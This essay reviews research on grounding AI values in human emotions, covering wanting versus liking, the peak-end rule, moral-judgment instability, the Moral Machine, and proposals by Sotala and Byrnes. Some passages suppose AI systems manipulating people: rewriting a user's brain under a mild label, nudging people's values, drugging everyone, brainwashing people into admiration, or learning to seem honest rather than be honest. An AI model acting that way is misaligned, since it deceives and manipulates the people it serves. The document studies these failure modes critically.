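The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates wanting a reward from liking it. Wanting is the pull that the reward, or a reminder of it, has on behaviour. Liking is the pleasure of getting it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how the distinction arose. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues tested this on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. After the researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas, the rats no longer ate or drank on their own, but they still licked their lips as usual when a sweet solution was put into their mouths. Their liking could also still change, because they gaped at the sweet taste once the researchers had taught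 them an aversion to it.

Wanting can also increase when there is nothing to like. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) used light to stimulate certain neurons in the amygdala whenever a rat came within two centimetres of a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Rats without this stimulation touched the rod a few times and then avoided it. The stimulated rats climbed over a barrier to reach the rod and took about 14 shocks per session, compared with fewer than 2 for the other rats.

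Two results count against the idea that these rats enjoyed the stimulation and put up with the shocks to get it. When the researchers offered the stimulation by itself, roughly 40% of the rats made no effort to get it, yet those rats were nearly as attracted to the rod as the rest. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* reports an earlier experiment in which a similar rod that gave no shocks did not become attractive.

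In people, the evidence for the split between wanting and liking is good, but the chemistry is less clear. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a tiny dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about such things. But *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* reports a clinical trial in which blocking opioid receptors, which animal researchers associate with pleasure, reduced wanting, while blocking dopamine had no robust effect. In another trial, *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, both kinds of drug made people work less hard for a reward. These trials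 count against assigning one chemical to each state, but not against the distinction itself, since the opioid blocker in the first trial lowered wanting selectively.

Clicks, purchases and repeat visits are mostly evidence of wanting. Berridge argues in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that the brain circuits for pleasure are small and fragile compared with those for wanting, which may be why intense desires are more common than intense pleasures. If so, an AI that learned only from behaviour would often be wrong to infer enjoyment from the desire in its data.

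### Why people choose more pain

People's memories of pleasure and pain also differ from what they felt at the time. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes a 1993 experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had participants hold a hand in cold water in two trials. One trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and went on for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which most people still found painful, but less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 participants chose the longer one.

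The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one (the peak-end rule). Suppose the colder water hurts at 8 out of 10 and the warmer water at 6. Multiplying pain by seconds gives 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. But the average of the worst and last moments is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so people remember the long trial as milder.

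Kahneman's group first tested the peak-end rule with short film clips. According to *From Experience to Memory*, viewers moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment. The best predictor of how they later judged the whole clip was a weighted average of their most extreme rating and their final one.

Patients reacted similarly to colonoscopies, bowel examinations that used to be painful. In 1996 Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman published ratings that patients had given every minute during the procedure, which lasted from four minutes to over an hour. The patients' overall judgements afterwards correlated with the worst pain and the pain at the end, and had almost no relation to how long the procedure had lasted. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) ran a trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at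 the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, against 4.9 for the others, and were somewhat more likely to return for another examination in later years.

Memory diverges from experience because people don't keep a running total of how they feel. A patient who is asked how a procedure was has to construct an answer from the moments that come to mind. *Affective integration in climate change communication* cites the theory that recent moments weigh more because they are easier to retrieve. People may also know that one trial was longer than another and still not use that knowledge. Something similar happens in animals, which give no verbal report. In *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, three monkeys preferred rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 8 units to the same series followed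 by 1 more unit.

The remembered feeling is not necessarily a mistake. A patient lives with the memory of a colonoscopy for years after half an hour of pain, and a milder memory may bring him back for an examination that saves his life. The volunteers who held their hands in cold water had no such benefit to gain, and hardly anyone would accept 30 extra seconds of pain for nothing if a researcher described the offer that way.

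### Predicting a feeling

People choosing between two jobs or two treatments imagine how each would make them feel. Psychologists call this affective forecasting, and for years they reported that people were bad at it. People expected a break-up, a failed bid for tenure or an election defeat to make them feel much worse than they later said they felt. Researchers gave two main reasons. People imagining an event think little about what else will be happening in their lives, and they underestimate how quickly they will adjust.

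Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual method exaggerates the error people make in predicting their feelings. A researcher typically describes an event, asks how happy the person will feel in general, and later asks how happy the person feels in general without mentioning the event. Levine's group suspected that people take the first question to mean how happy they will feel about the event. When they asked students how they had understood the questions, at least 75% of those who had answered the general question about a future election said they had taken it to mean their feelings about the election.

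Before the 2008 American presidential election, the group asked 394 students how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3 on a scale from 1 to 9. After the election, those asked about their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted, while those asked how they felt about Obama's victory were about as unhappy as they had predicted. Among both candidates' supporters, predictions correlated at 0.89 with later feelings about the result but only at 0.30 with later happiness in general.

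Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 studies, measuring overestimation in standard deviations. It averaged 0.80 when researchers asked a general question after a delay, and −0.01 when they asked about the event itself straight after it. When they asked about the event after a delay, the average was 0.37, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true value could be zero or as large as the one for general questions. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had done much of the original research, replied that Levine's group had left out contrary studies and misclassified or miscoded others. Those complaints concern the pooled figures, so the election result is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that people forecast everything well. McCain's supporters knew how they would feel about Obama, but if they had used that forecast to judge how much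 the election would affect their daily happiness, they would have overestimated the effect.

Levine and colleagues make the same point about real suffering, citing a 2004 study by Whalen and colleagues. Participants recorded their moods in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday moods were no different from before, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when researchers asked about the attacks. An AI would have concluded either that the attacks no longer affected them or that they were in distress, depending on whether it monitored their moods or asked about the attacks.

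Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* argues that people underestimate how bad it would feel to have conditions that are hard to imagine and that sufferers don't get used to, particularly mental illness and chronic pain. A health budget based on what healthy people expect to feel would therefore allocate too little money to these conditions.

### One at a time or side by side

The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that a preference can reverse when people see two options together instead of one at a time. He asked students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Some students saw only one of two dictionaries, and others saw both.

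| Dictionary | Average offer when seen alone | Average offer when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. People can judge the number of entries once they compare it with another dictionary's. The same difficulty explains why shoppers who read about only one number of dying birds showed such strong scope neglect.

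A 1998 experiment by Hsee found a reversal that was harder to defend. One group saw 24 intact pieces of crockery, and another saw the same 24 pieces plus 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones. The first group offered $33 for the smaller set, and the second offered $23 for the larger one. People who saw both sets offered $30 for the smaller and $32 for the larger.

Comparisons, which RLHF usually relies on when it has raters choose between two answers, can also distort judgment. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people who see options side by side exaggerate how much the difference will matter to them later. A customer in a shop can see that one television has a slightly sharper picture than the one next to it, but may never notice this at home with only one television. Similarly, a rater may choose between two chatbot answers because of a difference that the user, who receives only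 one, would not notice. Comparisons therefore give better evidence than separate judgments only if the feature that decides them matters to the person who lives with the result, as usable plates do.

### The same question a week later

A person may answer the same moral question differently on different days. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an agent could cause one death to save five other people. Participants rated whether the agent should do it on a seven-point scale, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The rating changed in 49% of cases. It crossed the midpoint in 14% of cases, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, and these ratings moved by more than half the length of the scale on average. Over half of the participants reversed at least one judgement.

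Changing one's mind for a good reason isn't a defect, so the researchers looked for signs of it and brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. Most changes didn't last, and people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had altered their opinion, and those in this group whose ratings did change accounted for about a sixth of all the changes. Other questionnaires about morality produce similar instability, so it isn't limited to these dilemmas, which may seem unusually hard.

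Random inconsistency is easier to deal with than a bias that everyone shares. Suppose every participant has a settled view but accidentally gives the opposite answer 7.6% of the time. Two answers would then conflict in 14% of cases, as they did in the study, and taking the majority of three answers would reduce the error rate to about 1.6%. But the people who kept changing their answers probably had no settled view, so asking them again would show only that they were undecided. Surveys of people's moral preferences for AI almost always ask each question once, according to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, so developers seldom find out who is undecided.

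Expertise in philosophy doesn't seem to stop the order of moral dilemmas from affecting people's judgments. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of dilemmas in different orders. Participants who judged the footbridge case before the switch case were more likely to treat the two alike, and the order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but neither this nor expertise on the specific issue reduced the effect.

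Such experiments compare groups, so they can't show exactly how many individuals would have answered differently. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this objection to earlier work on the wording of moral questions, and they test the same people with different wordings instead. The results for philosophers are still a problem for anyone who hopes that reflection will settle conflicts between feelings. If a philosopher adopts a principle because it fits her last two reactions, her principle depends on the order in which she happened to consider the cases.

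### Millions of strangers and a car without brakes

The largest study of moral disagreement between people is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve. The potential victims differed in number, age, sex, fitness and social status. Some were pets, and some were pedestrians crossing illegally.

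*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that visitors' strongest preferences worldwide were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences held across cultural groups, but their strength varied between three clusters of countries, which Awad's team called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and China, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. Visitors in the Southern cluster also favoured humans over pets less strongly, and women over men more strongly. In countries with greater economic inequality, visitors treated executives and homeless people more unequally.

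Suppose half of a car's future users want it to favour children heavily and the other half want it to ignore age. A model that averaged their answers would give children a slight advantage, which nobody asked for. *The Relativistic Car* explains that moral philosophy offers no easier answer. A moral relativist could accept that the right treatment differs between cultures, so the correct programming would change when the car crossed a border. A universalist has to say that at least one culture is mistaken, and the survey can't show which.

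Wide agreement does not settle what is right, either. Sparing the young was among the most widely shared preferences on the site, yet a German government commission on automated driving ruled out choosing victims by personal features such as age. Awad and his colleagues did not intend the results as a blueprint for cars, but other researchers have used them as a starting point for machine-learning models of moral decisions, as in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*.

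Critics of the design point out that the visitors chose to take part and that young, educated men were heavily over-represented, so the figures for a country describe its internet enthusiasts better than its population. Many visitors also left early or took part more than once. When *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* kept only people who had answered all 13 dilemmas in a session and had taken part only once, 51,122 out of 1.3 million remained.

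The format is a more serious problem, because every dilemma forced a choice between two certain outcomes and visitors could not ask the car to ignore a victim's age or status. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added an option to treat the two sides equally, and most people chose it for features such as these. The original question may therefore have produced much of the discrimination found in the answers. Visitors also judged the dilemmas as outside observers. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked people to imagine themselves as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and found that the answers depended strongly on the role. People tended to protect themselves, though less so as more lives were at stake. Some of the apparent disagreement between people could therefore come from their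 different positions in the situation.

### Which reaction should count?

A developer who wants an AI to learn from feelings has to choose among immediate, remembered, predicted and reflective reactions, or decide how to weigh them against each other. For example, an AI that planned colonoscopies and learned from patients' immediate reactions would keep total pain as low as possible. It would count every minute of pain, which patients don't do when they remember the procedure, but it would lose the benefits of a milder memory, such as more patients returning. It would also miss anything patients care about but don't feel at the time, such as not having cancer in ten years.

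An AI guided by remembered reactions would add the extra three minutes. That respects the view of the procedure that patients remember and later act on. But the AI would then ignore any pain that patients don't remember, however long it lasted.

A patient deciding whether to have his first colonoscopy can only predict how he will feel about it. He may be right about how unpleasant the examination will be. But an AI that relied on such predictions would miss what people learn only by going through an event, such as how little an awful half-hour affects the rest of the month.

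A patient who reflects can take the other reactions into account. He could learn about the peak-end rule and decide whether three more minutes of discomfort are worth a better memory. But reflection takes time and information, and infants and people with severe dementia can't do it. An AI that waited for everyone's considered view would have to ignore them or let someone else speak for them. It would also disregard feelings that are occasionally a better guide than the person's considered opinion, like Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim. The order of two examples can influence even a philosopher's principles, so the developer would have to decide how the patient should reflect, and for how long, before his answer counts.

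## How would an AI be built on human emotions?

Developers may not have to pick one kind of reaction. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposed that an AI should work out what a person feels good or bad about and how she came to feel that way. It could then predict what she would value in situations she has never faced.

### Why choices are a poor guide to values

Economists usually represent what a person wants as a utility function, a ranking of outcomes that they infer from her choices. People choose too inconsistently to fit such a ranking exactly, but Sotala thinks a worse problem is that the ranking leaves out the reasons for their choices.

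In a game called Less Is More, a child points at either a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and receives the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. An AI that inferred values from choices would wrongly conclude that they prefer two treats to five. It would make a similar mistake about an addict who takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it, and about anything else that people want without liking.

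Past choices also give little guidance when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above his land with no upper limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the decision seems right because it took away almost nothing landowners cared about and made air travel possible. An AI that had learned that people wanted to own the air above them, but not why, couldn't have worked out that the decision would seem right.

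### How a concept acquires a feeling

Sotala starts from the idea that evolution gave people a reward function favouring whatever had helped their ancestors reproduce. A child finds food, warmth and company rewarding from birth and gradually learns which situations lead to them. Learning about every situation separately would take too long, so she forms concepts, such as "home" or "friend", that group situations by the rewards they lead to.

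His evidence that learners form concepts this way comes partly from a DeepMind network that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, the network represented screens with similar expected scores in similar ways, even if they looked different. It also separated screens that looked alike but had different expected scores. This shows that reward can organise a learner's concepts, though human concepts may work differently.

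Sotala suggests that the brain records the value of a concept partly as affect. If so, high-school students' feelings about images of smoking or exercise should help predict whether they smoke or exercise, and one study he cites found this kind of link for health-related behaviours. Affect also changes with current needs, as a value function should. For example, rats usually dislike very salty water but like it when their bodies lack salt.

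Affect also spreads from one concept to another. A man who is afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then start to dread any occasion when someone might invite him to one. Reinforcement learners spread value in much the same way. If seeing a snake is worth −10 and each step of delay multiplies that by 0.9, arriving at the zoo is worth −9 and receiving the invitation is worth −8.1.

Sotala defines a person's values as the concepts that have become linked to reward in this way, so that she values them for their own sake. But the snake example is awkward for this definition. The man's dread spreads as the theory predicts, and an AI that inferred his values from the dread would record that he is against invitations. Yet he might want to be rid of the fear, like the man with the house spider.

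The theory does better at explaining how people respond to new situations. Sadness follows from the appraisal that something valuable is gone for good, whatever it is. Sotala quotes the psychologists Ira Roseman and Craig Smith, who point out that if cloning became possible, a man who wanted to clone himself and believed he had lost the chance would feel sad. Nobody's ancestors faced that loss, but an AI that understood the appraisal could predict the sadness.

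### From feelings to a ranking of outcomes

Suppose an AI is helping a widower decide whether to move to a flat near his daughter. It would first look for his sources of reward, which might include his grandchildren's company and the absence of pain in his knees. Sotala mentions food and physical pain, emotional reactions, moral intuitions, and perhaps basic needs for competence, autonomy and relationships. He thinks the AI could discover many of these sources itself.

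The AI would then map the man's concepts, such as his garden, the stairs and being a burden, and the affect attached to each. It would use this map to rank staying and moving, much as his own brain does when he considers how appealing each option is. If it was still unsure, it would model how much reward he would get from actually living in the flat, and how much he would come to value living there as a result.

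People's feelings often conflict, so the map may not give a consistent ranking. Sotala borrows Jonathan Haidt's account of how people resolve such conflicts. Abortion may feel wrong to someone when she thinks about the fetus and right when she thinks about the pregnant woman. She goes back and forth, building a case for each side, until one feels right. An AI could simulate this process with many more of her intuitions than she can keep in mind, and it could suggest cases she hadn't considered.

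An AI that simply maximised the widower's reward might alter his brain so that he loved the flat. Sotala would have the AI judge its own actions by the man's present values, as it judges any other outcome, so it would not be allowed to rewrite his brain if those values opposed it. But this safeguard depends on how the AI describes the action. The man would presumably refuse to let anyone rewrite his brain, but he might agree to "help with settling in", which could mean a milder version of the same thing.

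Sotala also accepts that the order in which someone considers her dilemmas could determine the values she ends up with, and he sees this as an opportunity. If she has no single correct set of final values, the AI might nudge her towards the set that is easiest to satisfy, as long as her current values allow it. AI systems might even guide the whole world towards values that as many people as possible could share. The more freedom an AI has to do this, the less its success depends on how accurately it learned people's original values.

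He concedes several weaknesses in his framework. It is too vague to make new, testable predictions. It also leaves out unemotional moral reasoning, so it wouldn't have predicted that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to dilemmas. The brain may have several reinforcement-learning systems, and he doesn't know how they would interact on moral questions. He calls his decision to focus on liking rather than wanting a preliminary conjecture.

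His most damaging concession is that he can't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. An addict's wish to quit could appear on the map as bad feelings about being a drug user, but that doesn't explain why the addict still takes the drug. Sotala had used a similar example of an addict to argue against utility functions.

### Starting from what mammals share

An AI that begins with no idea of what people value needs many examples, and it may do harm while it learns. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) suggest giving it a better first guess. They divide human values into those shared with other mammals, the effects of human cognition, and the results of several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. The AI would start with the mammalian part and learn the rest by observing people.

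For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay use seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each involves brain structures that mammals share, mostly deep below the cortex. For example, a young animal feels grief when it loses its mother, and grief drives animals to seek company.

Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that serves the family's pet for dinner because it knows that meat is nutritious but not that the family loves the animal. A robot that expected people to care for companions and grieve for them would at least have a reason to ask first.

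They also hope that many conflicts between people are shallower than they look. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may really want spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. An AI might find similar solutions to conflicts between cultures if everyone's values come from the same mammalian systems. But people can share a value and still fight because of it, just as two stags fight when they want the same mate. The list also includes rage alongside care, without specifying how much weight either should get.

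Another obstacle is that many findings in psychology and biology fail to replicate, according to Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*. They recommend repeating the most important studies before anyone builds on them. The research on incidental disgust shows why this matters.

### Giving an AI social instincts

Sarma and Hay would use mammalian emotions as a first guess about what people value. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wants to give an AI drives of its own, modelled on human social instincts. He has in mind a hypothetical AI that learns the way the human brain does, with a reward function that programmers can write as they like.

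*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with random settings and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genes. Evolution could make sugar rewarding by connecting the tongue to the Steering Subsystem. It is much harder to explain how a friend's happiness became rewarding, because each brain has to learn the concept of a friend's happiness, and the genes don't specify where the cortex will store it.

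Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) tentatively favours letting an AI watch many videos of people until it forms its own concepts of their emotions. Programmers would then find those concepts inside the network and label them. They would make the AI pay attention to people, and reward it according to the emotions it inferred in them.

Byrnes wants to copy two human drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. "Approval Reward" applies when the friend is thinking about you, and makes you want her to like and admire you. He would leave out the corresponding drives towards enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights. But editing the drives may have side effects. Byrnes has suggested that a sense of fairness might come from the same reactions as jealousy,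 in which case removing jealousy could weaken the sense of fairness.

He doesn't think either drive is safe by itself. An AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward counteracts this in people by making them proud of respecting others' wishes and following social norms. But an AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into admiring it.

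Byrnes therefore hopes to make an AI proud of being honest, whether or not anyone would catch it lying. He thinks people can develop this kind of pride in two ways. A man may become a proud wine expert because the friends he admires are wine experts, or because he loves wine and comes to admire others who love it. Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AI. Its friends would approve whenever it seemed honest, so it would probably learn to seem honest before learning to be honest. He prefers the second, in which an AI that hates being confused comes to take pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. He bases this preference partly on his own temperament. He expects the plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

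Even a well-designed drive needs a way to stay accurate. If the AI keeps updating its feelings from labels of good and bad behaviour, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what its designers meant. If it stops updating, its old feelings will lose their intended meaning as the world and its own understanding change. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and has no solution. The same dilemma would apply to Hinton's AI mother, whose care is supposed to last.

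Researchers have tested only small pieces of such designs. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) trained simple networks on a game with two characters, Frog and Toad, in which loss of energy stood for distress. Under some conditions, the networks represented a character's own distress and the other's in similar ways, and these shared representations supported cooperation. According to Wyrick, network size mattered because an overly large network can memorise each situation separately without forming shared representations. Wyrick designed the game to promote cooperation, so the networks might behave differently where helping didn't benefit the helper.

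### Learning from pulses and faces

Before 2025, most experiments with emotional signals used small systems and narrow tasks. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, had four experienced drivers steer a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each while a sensor measured the pulse in one finger. When people are startled or afraid, blood moves away from their fingers and the pulse there weakens. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view through the windscreen. Its typical error on new footage was between 0.10 and 0.19, and it predicted weak pulses close to walls and in tight turns.

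They then trained a driving agent with a mixture of two rewards:

$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{r}$$

Here r is the task reward, r̃ is the predicted pulse strength, and λ sets how much the task counts. Suppose driving at a certain speed earns a task reward of 0.8, and the predicted pulse is 0.9 on an open stretch and 0.3 beside a wall. If λ is 0.5, the agent's combined reward is 0.85 on the open stretch and 0.55 beside the wall, and the lower reward serves as a warning before the agent hits anything.

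On each of three tasks (driving fast, getting far from the start and reaching a goal), the agent learned faster from a suitable mixture of the task reward and the pulse reward than from either alone. The pulse reward could also reduce collisions during training. This is good evidence that fear can speed up learning. But McDuff and Kapoor measured success by the task reward, which they had written themselves. The drivers' pulses helped the agent succeed by that measure sooner, but weren't used to choose it.

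In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues let facial expressions influence the goal of a network that draws simple sketches of cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. A webcam recorded the faces of 28 people as they looked at 334 sketches, and software measured their expressions. In a small pilot study, people had looked more content and amused when viewing sketches they rated highly, and had frowned more at those they rated poorly. The researchers therefore trained the network to draw sketches predicted to produce more smiles and fewer frowns.

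The retrained network drew cats with bigger, smiling faces and whiskers. New viewers of its sketches looked more amused and less sad than viewers of the original network's sketches. When other people had to choose between the two networks' sketches, they chose the retrained network's about 62% of the time (2,843 times to 1,770). This second test is valuable because it didn't rely on viewers' facial expressions. Jaques and colleagues also claim that an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. Their experiment can't support that claim, because drawing a nicer cat doesn't conflict with anyone's interests.

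In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded the faces of people watching an agent perform a task badly. A network learned to infer from the faces which events in the task earned more reward. The researchers could then use viewers' live reactions to improve the agent. The network could also evaluate the movements of a robot handling objects, a task it wasn't trained on.

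Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, predicted viewers' feelings from the videos they watched rather than from their faces. They collected more than 60,000 videos, along with people's reports of which emotions the videos caused or which videos were more pleasant. Other researchers' networks for recognising actions in videos could learn to predict these answers, though with plenty of room for improvement. A system could use such a network to predict that a scene would upset people, but not to decide whether they ought to see it anyway, as with footage of a famine.

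### A simulated user's feelings

In *RLVER* (2025), Peisong Wang, Ruotian Ma and colleagues trained a language model with emotional rewards. The model talked to simulated users, each a language model playing a person with a particular background and problem. The simulated user updated an emotion score during the conversation, and the researchers used that score as the reward. On a test of emotional support, a model with seven billion parameters improved from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 and kept most of its ability in mathematics and coding.

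This is a large improvement, and simulated users can provide far more feedback than 28 people with webcams. But the test also relied on simulated users, so it mainly shows that the model became better at pleasing the kind of user it had trained with. The score is also a language model's estimate of how a person would feel, not a measurement of anyone's emotion, and the estimate may be wrong. A developer would need to compare the scores with the reactions of real people in similar conversations, and ask those people a month later whether they were still glad of the advice.

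### What a face reveals

Real faces are hard to interpret, too. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that facial expressions don't match emotions consistently enough for anyone to read emotions from faces alone. For example, people scowl in about 30% of cases when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or hear a bad joke.

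Suppose 50 of 1,000 people in a shop are angry, 30% of them are scowling, and 10% of the others are scowling for other reasons. A camera would record 15 angry scowls and 95 other scowls. If the system labeled every scowl as anger, about 86% of those labels would be wrong, and it would still miss 35 of the 50 angry people.

Jaques and colleagues ran into this problem. One viewer smiled broadly at a drawing that was no better than a scribble. Others smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own faces on the screen. The researchers cite earlier work showing that people often smile when frustrated. Viewers also tended to look sadder as they saw more sketches, so the same expression could mean different things early and late in a session.

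Their network improved anyway, probably because many of these errors didn't depend on the sketch. If people smile at their own faces equally often whatever the network draws, the extra smiles don't affect its comparison of two sketches. Comparisons don't remove errors that depend on the sketch, such as laughter at a ridiculous rhinoceros. A driver's pulse is similarly ambiguous. It may weaken because he is in danger or because something harmless has startled him.

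Better sensors and more information about the situation would help an AI identify what people feel. The experiments would still provide little evidence about whether those feelings convey sound values, because driving into walls is bad by any standard and a recognisable rhinoceros is clearly better than a scribble. To test the feelings themselves, researchers would need a task in which following them leads to a result that people reject on reflection. For example, they could train a simulated robot nurse on children's facial expressions and see whether it still gave injections.

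## Can values be separated from bias in human evaluations?

A researcher who tests a robot nurse already knows that injections are good for children, so she can tell when their screams have misled it. An AI that learned its values from the screams wouldn't know that. It would have to work out from the reactions themselves which reflect people's values and which reflect a bias. Computer scientists have mostly studied this problem using choices rather than feelings, but their results apply to both.

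### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function and the system learns how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches someone behave and infers the reward function that would explain it. For example, a robot that sees a woman walk around a puddle every morning might infer that she dislikes wet feet.

People sometimes choose badly, so the system also needs a model of how they choose. The standard model treats people as noisily rational, which means that they choose better options more often but not always. If someone chooses between A and B, the probability that she picks A is:

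$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}}$$

Here R is how rewarding each option is for her, and β is how reliably she picks the better one. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost never makes a mistake.

With β set to 1, this is the formula that reward models use, and a gap of one point means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. The gap can also be calculated from the rater's choices. If a rater prefers answer A to answer B 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 2.7, or about one point. If β is 2, the same choices imply a gap of half a point.

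The gap is the same whatever caused her choices. The formula allows only for random mistakes. More choices would make the estimate of the gap more precise, even if she preferred A only because it flattered her.

### Three men who run from spiders

A more sophisticated system might try to learn a person's biases and values together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, and an observer sees only the behaviour that the planner produces, rationally or not, from the reward function.

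Suppose three men always run from spiders:

| What being near a spider is worth to him | His planner | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Perfectly rational, so he picks the best option | Runs |
| 0 | Phobic, so he runs whatever he values | Runs |
| +10 | Perfectly irrational, so he picks the worst option | Runs |

A helpful AI would keep spiders away from a man who hates them, offer treatment to a man with a phobia of them, and fill a spider-lover's house with them. But it couldn't tell these three men apart by their behaviour.

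The proof is that for any reward function, some planner could ignore it and still produce the observed behaviour, as the phobic man's planner does. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything a person does. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows what they would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

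The AI can't solve this by acting cautiously, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its losses at least half as large as the worst possible. An AI that can't rule out any reward function therefore can't rule out losses that large.

The same problem arises with the shoppers whose offers hardly depended on how many birds they would save. They may care about every bird but ignore the number when deciding how much to offer. Or they may want relief from an upsetting picture, in which case offering about the same amount each time is rational. Calling their answers biased assumes the first explanation.

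### Why simplicity doesn't help

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theory that a man hates spiders is about as simple as the theory that he loves them and always does the opposite of what he wants, even though the second seems needlessly complicated. They measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce its planner and reward function.

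Any program that specifies a person's values and his planner, the process that turns values into actions, can also produce his behaviour with a small addition. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The theory that he values nothing and just behaves this way is close to that minimum, because it consists of his behaviour and a reward function that is always zero. The theory that he values doing exactly what he does is nearly as short. Reversing both the values and the planner of any theory adds little more than two minus signs, so we can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite by preferring simpler theories.

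The theory that most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of those people's biases would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the accepted theory is longer but don't prove it. They also concede that complexity depends on the programming language and that someone could design a language in which the right theory was the shortest, though the designer would need to know that theory first.

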